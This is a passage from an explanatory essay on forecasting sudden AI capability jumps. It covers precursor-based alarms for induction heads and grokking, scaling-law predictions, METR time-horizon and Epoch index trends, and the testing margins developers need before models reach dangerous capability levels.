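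Schaeffer and colleagues' advice to check a jump with a continuous score remains sound. Zhao and colleagues followed it, but their results show that a continuous score is not enough when there is only one model at each size. It can rule out a jump created by the scoring, but it cannot show whether the ability becomes possible at that size or the training run was just lucky. Repeating the largest training runs with many seeds would settle this, but it is too expensive.

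## Predicting a jump before it happens

Researchers found most of the precursors described so far by looking back after a jump. Nanda and colleagues, for example, identified their five frequencies in a network that had already learned to add. A forecaster has to predict while the score is still flat, without knowing whether the run will ever succeed.

### What a forecast has to include

A useful forecast specifies an ability and the test that will show it, because a prediction that a model will "get better at reasoning" is almost impossible to get wrong. It also has to come early enough to act on. Researchers call the time between the warning and the jump the lead. The forecast should give an interval as well as a single date, and if a forecaster claims 90% confidence, about 90% of their intervals should contain the jump.

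The remaining requirement is a false-alarm rate, the share of runs without the ability in which the alarm goes off anyway. An alarm that went off at step 100 of every training run would come before nearly every jump, often by a long way, but it would be useless because it would also go off in runs where the ability never appears. Researchers can detect this flaw only by testing the alarm on such runs.

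In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) set out these requirements and tried to meet them. Howe notes that some failed runs would have succeeded with more training, so an alarm in one of them may not be a mistake. The clearest test comes from runs that the researcher deliberately made incapable of learning the ability.

### Thirty runs that differed only in their seed

Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which sequences sometimes repeat, varying only the random seed. All 30 developed induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. Howe counted the ability as present once a model's advantage on repeated sequences passed a fixed level in two successive tests. The models reached this point between training steps 5,650 and 7,400.

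The precursor was the previous-token head, which an induction head depends on. Howe issued a warning when a score for attention to the previous token reached 0.10, and compared this rule with two others. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the runs showed the warning sign in the same order as they later gained the ability.

| Sign | Rank correlation with the time of the jump | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
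| Previous-token head forms | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Copying improves slightly | −0.03 | No useful timing |

The loss rule ranked the runs just as well but gave almost no warning. Howe had chosen its threshold in hindsight to make the rule perform as well as possible, yet in at least one run the loss crossed that threshold 25 steps after the jump. A rule can therefore have a good rank correlation even if it only detects each jump as it happens.

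To turn the alarm into a forecast, Howe measured the gap between alarm and jump in 15 of the runs and used it to predict an interval for the jump in each of the other 15. The intervals were typically 300 steps wide, and all 15 jumps fell inside them. But anyone who had seen a few of these runs could have guessed step 6,525 for all of them and been within 875 steps every time. The precursor narrowed a range of 1,750 steps to 300, a real gain, but smaller than the correlation suggests.

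The rule also worked in settings Howe had not used to build it. Howe fixed every number in advance and then trained new models. With a wider network and less repetition in the text, all 10 jumps fell inside their predicted intervals. With a different artificial language, 9 of 10 did, matching the 90% Howe had aimed for.

The fixed gap turned out to depend on the pace of learning. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs with various settings, however, the alarm came after 74% to 90% of the time to the jump, with a median of 84%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a multiple:

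time of jump ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times

In a further test at a new learning rate, all five jumps fell inside this interval. For an alarm at step 5,000, the rule predicts a jump at about step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. That interval is about four times as wide as the original one because it has to allow for settings that change the pace of learning. Howe has no explanation for the 84% figure, so there is little reason to assume it holds for other abilities.

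### A language designed to fool the alarm

To measure the false-alarm rate, Howe trained 15 models that could not develop induction heads. Ten were trained on text without any repetition, and five had only one layer. The alarm never went off, but this is only limited reassurance because in the runs without repetition, a previous-token head had no use and never formed.

Howe then built a "trap" language in which the token before the current one helps predict the next, so a previous-token head is useful even without repetition. In 10 runs that could not learn induction, the head formed every time, and the simple rule raised 10 false alarms.

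Requiring a second sign at the same test, a slight improvement in copying, solved the problem. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the improvement in copying also produced false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combined rule produced no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs that did learn induction, it ranked the jumps perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

Howe reports that the combined rule gave no false alarms across 33 blocked runs. Even if those runs were typical, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%, since a 9% rate would produce no false alarms in 33 runs about one time in twenty. Howe also needed to know what the previous-token head does in order to see why the simple rule might fail and how to repair it.

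All of this evidence concerns one ability in very small models, mostly trained on artificial languages. Public language models add some support, since the previous-token head appeared before the ability in seven series of models from three families. But the saved copies are often too far apart to measure how much earlier it appeared. OLMo-2 had the head but not the ability after 1 billion tokens, and the next copy Howe tested had been trained on 21 billion. Each series also has only one run per setting, so it cannot show whether the precursor explains differences between seeds.

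For induction heads, at least, Howe's rule supplies a date, which children's mismatched gestures do not.

### Alarms for grokking

During grokking, the training score is already perfect and the test score is flat, so researchers have looked for other signs of the coming jump. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used the training loss in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They trained small transformers on arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they measured how strongly the loss oscillated in the first 400 steps and compared this with accuracy on new problems after 10,000 steps. The two measures appeared to follow similar patterns across the combinations.

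Irina Rish, one of the researchers, explained in Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* that some quantity often fluctuates strongly before a major transition in a complex system, as in the brain before an epileptic seizure. Van der Maas and Molenaar expected anomalous variance in children's answers for a similar reason. Rish suggested that researchers could save computing time by stopping runs that show no early oscillation.

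Relying on Notsawo and colleagues' method to predict a jump would be risky on this evidence. It predicts whether a network will generalise but not when, and a run that had not generalised by step 10,000 might have done so later. High learning rates also increased the oscillations the method uses as its signal, without necessarily leading to generalisation. Notsawo and colleagues included failed runs in their comparison but did not calculate a false-alarm rate.

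Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured curvature by checking whether the order of two training steps matters. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w* = 1, and the step size is 0.1. The slope of the loss is always 1 on one batch of examples and equals *w* on another. Training on the first batch and then the second moves the weight to 0.9 and then to 0.81. Reversing the order moves it to 0.9 and then to 0.8. If both slopes were constant, the order would make no difference. Xu divides the gap between the two results by the product of the two step lengths, which gives 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 1 here. Xu treats the measure as a warning of grokking when it reaches at least 10 times its starting value and exceeds 20.

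Xu tested the alarm on translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm came before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that learned the first task and at least 14 of the 15 that learned the second. It came between 200 and 112,000 steps ahead.

Such a wide range makes the alarm a poor guide to timing. Two of the command runs had the same learning rate and both raised the alarm at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fitted a formula that relates the lead to the time of generalisation, with an excellent fit (R² = 0.99):

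lead = 0.149 × (time of generalisation)^1.18

A forecaster can't use the formula directly, because it requires the time of generalisation, which is what the forecast is supposed to provide. The formula also fits well partly because of how the lead is defined. The lead is the time of generalisation minus the time of the alarm, and in the slow runs the alarm came so early that the lead almost equals the time of generalisation. For the slowest run, which generalised at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

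False alarms are also a concern. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature rose 30- to 50-fold in runs without weight decay that never generalised, more than enough to meet the first of the alarm's two conditions. Interventions provide better evidence that curvature matters. Adding noise that increased curvature made the command network generalise about 32% sooner, and suppressing the related weight changes delayed or prevented generalisation.

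Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, looked at how a network's internal activity spreads over different directions. If direction *k* accounts for a share p_k of the variation and there are *d* directions, the spectral entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d

When activity is split equally among four directions, its entropy is 1, while a split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% gives 0.68. Low entropy therefore means that the activity has become concentrated in a few directions. In each of ten runs on addition modulo 97, entropy fell sharply before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

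Truong and colleagues also used entropy to predict the remaining time:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, this gives about 4,700 steps until generalisation. The interval for a single run is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so the network might generalise at once or after more than 10,000 steps. The reported forecasts about 12,000 steps ahead are counted from the point where the error first fell below 20%, which nobody could have recognised during the run. The average error of 3.2% applies to forecasts made one step before generalisation.

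| Sign | Lead | Runs that did not generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating loss | Seen in the first 400 steps, but gives no date | Included in the comparison, with no false-alarm rate |
| Curvature | 200 to 112,000 steps | Curvature also rose in earlier arithmetic runs |
| Spectral entropy | 1,020 steps on average | Entropy also collapsed in networks without attention |

The last entry is the strongest evidence against using entropy as an alarm, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in entropy is not enough for generalisation. The warning was also less reliable when networks had to learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. All ten networks learned the task, but entropy fell sharply beforehand in only five. The researchers suspect that the other five generalised too quickly for their method to detect the fall.

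Howe tested several grokking alarms on 466 runs and found that success in one setting did not reliably predict success in another. On handwritten digits, a combination of signs gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, with no false alarms in blocked runs. It failed when Howe changed the training so that weight size no longer indicated when generalisation would come. In a set of arithmetic runs, no rule kept false alarms to 5%, because some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jumps.

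### Predicting induction heads from the training settings

A forecaster may not need to watch a run at all if its settings determine when a jump will come. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings predict when induction heads start to form. They are the number of texts in each training update, B, and the number of tokens in each text, C:

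number of updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, this puts the change at about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With batches of 128 texts, it puts the change at about 1,300 updates, or 170 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the change after fewer updates but more tokens. Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

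The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. Part of this correlation comes from the conversion to tokens, because both numbers include B × C and the settings cover a huge range. A forecast can fit this pattern and still be far off for an individual model. For the Pythia models, which train on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula predicts about 820 million tokens. But Howe found almost no sign of induction in them at 1.07 billion tokens and a strong ability in the next saved copies, at about 2.1 billion.

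Aoyama and colleagues also found settings in which induction heads never formed, including texts of 16 tokens or fewer. In artificial text, whether the heads formed depended on how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it again. When 10% of positions repeated an earlier token, the heads formed if the same token followed again at least 30% of the time. They never formed if it followed again only 10% of the time, however common the repeats were.

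This kind of forecast complements Howe's. The formula gives a rough time for the jump before training starts, but it gives the same time for every seed. The precursor can then refine that estimate during the run. Researchers don't yet know how many other abilities emerge at times that depend so simply on the settings.

### Using smaller models to predict larger ones

Companies often want to know what a larger model will be able to do before they pay to train it. If all existing models score at chance, their ordinary test scores can't be used to predict when that will change. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues looked for differences between such models that those scores didn't show. They did this by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on examples of the task. McClelland and Jenkins had similarly used brief training on conflict problems to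 distinguish two versions of a network that gave the same answers.

The more examples they used, the weaker the models in which the ability appeared. Snell and colleagues measured strength by the loss on ordinary text and located the loss at which the score first rose above chance. They repeated this with different numbers of examples, *D*, and fitted a curve:

loss at which the ability appears = k (log D)^α + C

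Here k, α and C are constants they estimated for each task. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples a user might put in a prompt, to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the curve to copies of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the stronger copies to measure how far ahead the method worked. On MMLU's exam questions, the first model to show the ability was trained with 4.3 times as much computation as the strongest model needed to predict it. The ratio was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions. Forecasts that used only weaker models failed.

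A difference of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also predicted when models in the LLaMA 2 series would begin to solve difficult programming problems, which the largest model, with 70 billion weights, almost never solved. They expected the ability to appear at a loss only 0.15 lower than that model's, but reaching that loss would take about 325 billion weights, with an interval from 250 to 500 billion. Checking the forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data.

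All four tests they could check involved abilities that appeared in the larger models. The tests therefore show how well the method predicts when an ability will appear, but not how often it would predict an ability that never appears.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 public models from 21 families instead of training a new series. Three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on standard tests. Ruan and colleagues used these dimensions and an S-shaped curve to predict performance on other tasks. On such a curve, equal gains in general ability could raise the score from 2% to 12%, then 50%, then 88%. The improvement would look sudden if only two or three of the models existed.

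Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those based on the amount of computation. Ruan and colleagues also published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion weights. The forecasts held up well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to models that already existed.

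Their method needs a few models that already do slightly better than chance, whereas fine-tuning can be useful before any model does. Their method also predicts one score from others, so forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet requires first estimating its results on the standard tests. That may be feasible within one family of models, where the main dimension rises steadily with the logarithm of computation, but it is harder when a company changes its methods.

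Both approaches predict what a typical model of a given strength can do. But Baherwani and colleagues found that small models differing only in random seed can acquire a skill at very different times or not at all. A forecast for one expensive training run should therefore give the probability that the model will learn the skill, as well as the model size at which the skill is expected.

### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

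*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to the wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. As models improve, they generally assign a higher probability to the correct answer, but their scores also depend on the probabilities they give the wrong ones. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 6%. The larger model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the smaller model did.

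Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely performance on each question followed the amount of computation, using five families of models. On a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations. That share fell to about 40% when they compared only the available options, and it fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong. The Brier score, which is continuous and had removed some apparent jumps in the 2023 paper on emergent abilities, did not restore the lost predictability, so a continuous score can still be hard to forecast. They suggest that forecasters should also model how the probabilities of wrong answers change.

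*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, varied erratically or showed no trend. The same test could also give different results in different studies. Scores on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study's models but improved predictably in another's, where details such as the number of answer choices were different.

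This figure comes from one collection of models and tests, so it is not a general rate for AI abilities. In one case that had seemed to show no trend, Lourie and colleagues also found one when they looked at a wider range of models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss on ordinary text is a good guide to ability as long as the training data stay the same.

More flexible methods can improve the average forecast. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict scores from the records of public models. Its average error on 66 tests was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models it had not seen. But a low average error can hide a missed jump. Missing a 60-point jump on one of the 66 tests would raise the average error by only 0.9 points.

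### When nobody knows the precursor

Howe could begin with the previous-token head because earlier research had shown how induction works. Nobody has such an explanation for most abilities that people want to forecast. General signs such as curvature and entropy don't require one, but they are easier to misread. Howe tried such a sign, and in early tests it gave warnings 34,200 steps ahead. On new runs it raised false alarms. It had mostly been detecting the changes Howe had made to the training rather than the approach of generalisation.

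To find an unknown precursor, researchers would need many training runs that acquire the ability and others that cannot, and they would have to save copies of the models often enough to catch what changes first. They could then look for internal changes that appear before the jump in the successful runs and are absent in the blocked ones. Finally, they would have to settle on a rule for predicting the jump and then test it, unchanged, on new runs, including some designed to fool it, as Howe's trap language was.

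Howe thinks a library of blocked runs is the most useful thing AI companies could take from this work. To block induction, Howe only had to remove repetition from the text or a layer from the network. Blocking a skill such as planning a long project would be much harder, because nobody knows exactly which training texts it depends on. The largest models also usually have only one full training run each, so companies would have to develop the alarm on smaller models and check whether it still worked as size and training methods changed.

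Forecasters can measure behaviour more finely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which can measure chances of success too small to show up on an ordinary test and predict how they grow with model size. But finer measurement doesn't always help predict when a jump will happen. In Howe's 30 runs, copying improved slightly before the jump, but that improvement didn't indicate which models would jump first.

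## Have frontier models improved smoothly or in jumps?

Howe forecast jumps in small networks whose training differed in only a few known ways. Frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, are harder to compare because they come out at irregular intervals and each differs from the last in size, data and training method. Researchers who track AI progress over calendar time therefore rely mainly on broad measures that combine many tests.

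### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced one of these measures in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their typical completion time as a measure of each task's difficulty. A model then attempts every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as

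chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. If *h* is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon is measured in the time a person would need, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter.

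OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled just over four times since GPT-5.

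The pace has increased. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is equivalent to about 110 days.

The rate of growth is better established than the horizon of any particular model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the statistical method, because its earlier set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

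The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a constant rate, their horizons would rise rapidly between 2 and 30 minutes, which would look like a jump on a plot.

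### How a smooth trend can contain abrupt successes

METR's fitted curve for GPT-5 averages over uneven performance on individual tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5's success rate was near 50%, but it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If models learned each task all at once, but at different times, their total score on a set of 228 tasks would rise in steps of about 0.4 percentage points, too small to see. The quantisation model explains the smooth decline of loss in the same way. A visible jump would require many tasks to depend on the same missing skill. If 40 of the tasks depended on it, learning that skill would raise the score by about 18 percentage points.

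A smooth trend is thus a poor guide to when a model will manage a particular task. With β = 1, models solve a fifth of tasks of a given length when their horizon is a quarter of that length, and four-fifths when it is four times that length. Between those two points the horizon grows sixteenfold, or doubles four times, which takes more than 14 months at the current pace. A forecaster who knew the trend perfectly could still be wrong by many months about any one of those tasks.

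### An index of many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many published tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, so it can compare models that took different tests. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without this kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year.

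Individual releases depart from that line. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 136.6 in September 2024 and its larger o1 scored 142.7 three months later, a gain of 6 points when the trend would give about 3.7. The next record, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came more than three months later and added only 2 points. The uncertainty interval for o1-mini alone spans 5 points, so we can't tell from these scores whether the gain from o1-mini to o1 was a real jump. Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 154 on the index by November 2025.

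Epoch AI also found a change of slope. The best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. But the index's growth is estimated to have sped up five months before the first reasoning model came out, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

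A bend is also hard to distinguish from steady acceleration. Epoch AI has compared seven possible shapes for such records, including a single straight line, two lines joined at a breakpoint, and several curves that steepen continuously. Van der Maas and Molenaar had the same problem distinguishing a step from a smooth trend in children's scores, but they could retest the same child within three weeks, while Epoch AI has to wait for the next model release.

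The pace may have changed again in late 2025. METR staff worked inside Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for eleven weeks in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

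Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. If the estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two, which is a large change of slope but not a jump.

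### One model's ability to attack software

A broad index can hide a jump in a narrower skill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning flaws into working attacks. It was also well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in this skill, although the two models were level on a range of other cybersecurity tests.

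Epoch AI considered the evidence on finding flaws much less clear. The number of newly disclosed flaws rose sharply after the announcement, but Anthropic had also started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. More searching would turn up more flaws even if the model were no better at finding them.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar contrast between tests, with continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Steady progress could produce that difference, as it does with long answers that must be completely right. If an attack has 30 independent steps, raising the chance of success at each from 90% to 97% raises the chance of completing it from 4% to 40%.

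Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos does not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, though it describes the renewed ability to make models larger as effectively a break. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the research organisation IAPS, describes another notable jump in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. Two jumps two months apart are hard to distinguish from fast, steady improvement that the public sees only at releases.

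The seven-month lead is good evidence that one released model exceeded expectations at one skill. It is weak evidence about how Mythos learned that skill during training, and the learning could have been gradual. Whether it was sudden or gradual may not matter much to people who defend software, because they lose seven months of preparation either way.

### From adding numbers to a Millennium Prize problem

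Progress in mathematics has been even more striking. This table is based on a short history by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

| Date | What the leading models could do |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Could not reliably add four-digit numbers |
| 2024 | Solved hardly any problems in a high-school competition |
| 2025 | Reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
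| Earlier in 2026 | Solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though some may have had little attention or similar published solutions |
| Autumn 2026 | Had solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics questions, each with a million-dollar prize for its solution. Models have now also solved hundreds of other important problems, some of which specialists had worked on for decades.

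Each row of the table is a different test that a model either passes or fails, so progress looks like a series of jumps. Nobody has measured how far apart the tests are in difficulty, so we can't draw a curve through them. The record does show that models took about three years to go from unreliable addition to solving a problem that no human had solved.

Part of that speed may come from making more attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries. A hundred independent attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give it more than 99%. A correct proof can be recognised by checking it, so the failed attempts can be discarded. A company could therefore start solving much harder problems by spending more on each one, without changing the model. Patel's interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) covered both the Navier–Stokes work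 and systems in which many agents work together.

Expectations in the field had often been lower. A section of Patel's interview with the mathematician Terence Tao is titled "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer". Epoch AI's interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt covered whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem, and its title suggests that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged", or uneven, for a long time. The Navier–Stokes result answers the question about the prize problems but doesn't refute the expectation of unevenness, and "a lot longer" is too vague to score.

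AI abilities have remained uneven. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. An observer in 2024 would have been wrong to assume that an AI able to solve a Millennium Prize problem would also be inventing new theories.

### What can make a release look like a jump

Suppose a company's models improve internally at a steady 14 index points a year. If it releases one every three months, the public sees steps of 3.5 points. If it then waits nine months, the next step is 10.5 points, even though the rate of improvement hasn't changed. Long flat periods can arise in the same way. GPT-4 has had the longest run at the top of the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but researchers were still developing new models and methods during that run.

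Several other causes can produce a step between two releases, and each requires a different check.

| Possible cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | A company holds a finished model back | Plot scores by the date training ended |
| More computing power | A much larger model | Compare with the trend for models trained with similar amounts of computation |
| New training method | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Train the same model with and without it |
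| New tools or more attempts | Many agents working on one proof | Give the older model the same tools and attempts |
| Abrupt learning | A skill appears within one training run | Test copies saved throughout that run |

Outsiders can rarely carry out these checks. METR gives each model tools and a program that lets it work in many steps, and METR adjusts this set-up to avoid failures unrelated to ability. Its trend therefore includes improvements in how people use models as well as in the models. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what AI can do at a given date, but it means the trend can't show how models learn.

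Larger training runs have not reliably brought larger jumps. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and such progress might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. Companies did greatly expand reinforcement learning, and several trained models much larger than GPT-4. But GPT-5's horizon was just over 2 hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without very large jumps.

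### How forecasters read the record

Patel takes the rise in mathematics as a preview of progress in other fields. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. A company can try an idea, measure whether it makes training more efficient, and keep it if it does.

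The argument is weakest on how much of AI research consists of problems that are easy to check. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI ability. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

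Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to any extrapolation from benchmarks. Naam compared estimates of the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

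These ratios could hold even if METR measured its own tasks correctly. METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that horizons probably differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. The slower growth matters more than the ratios. A constant ratio would only delay the forecast date, but a widening gap would mean the benchmark trend overstates the pace of progress in real work.

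Patel also recorded a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the explosion above 50%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

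Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over whether better software alone could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Suppose, for example, that each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take 9 months and then less than 7, so progress keeps speeding up. If each requires three times as much, the next two take 18 months and then 27, so progress slows down.

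Both cases begin with the same 12 months, so they are hard to tell apart from the early record. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast shows that AI can speed up AI research, but not how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. A jump in one skill, such as exploiting software flaws, would not show which case is right either. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give the explosive case a high probability, and a year or two of further measurements would be more useful here than another striking result in mathematics.

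### Testing before a model becomes dangerous

Developers test for dangerous abilities at intervals and try to act before a model reaches a level they consider unsafe. They need a margin because a model can improve between tests. This table shows how much a time horizon would grow between tests if it doubled every 3.6 months, with and without an additional jump equal to seven months of progress, the size of Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting flaws.

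| Time between tests | Growth on the trend | Growth with a seven-month jump as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 6.9 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 12 times |

A developer who tests every three months and trusts the trend could continue safely with a horizon at just over half the dangerous level. To allow for the jump as well, the developer would need a horizon below about a seventh of that level. If the measured horizon could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the safe level falls to about a sixteenth. More frequent testing reduces the margin needed for growth between tests, but not the margin needed for a jump, unless the tests detect the jump while it is under way.

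Catching a sudden change during training could require very frequent tests. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed over a span of 1 to 2% of training, which would be one or two days of a 100-day run. METR's full evaluation of a model takes at least one to two weeks. Developers could run a shorter test more often, or monitor a precursor if they know one, and run the full evaluation only when something changes.

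Tests of a single dangerous skill also need enough attempts. If a model fails a task six times out of six, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 39%, since a model with that chance would fail all six about one time in twenty. A much lower chance would be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

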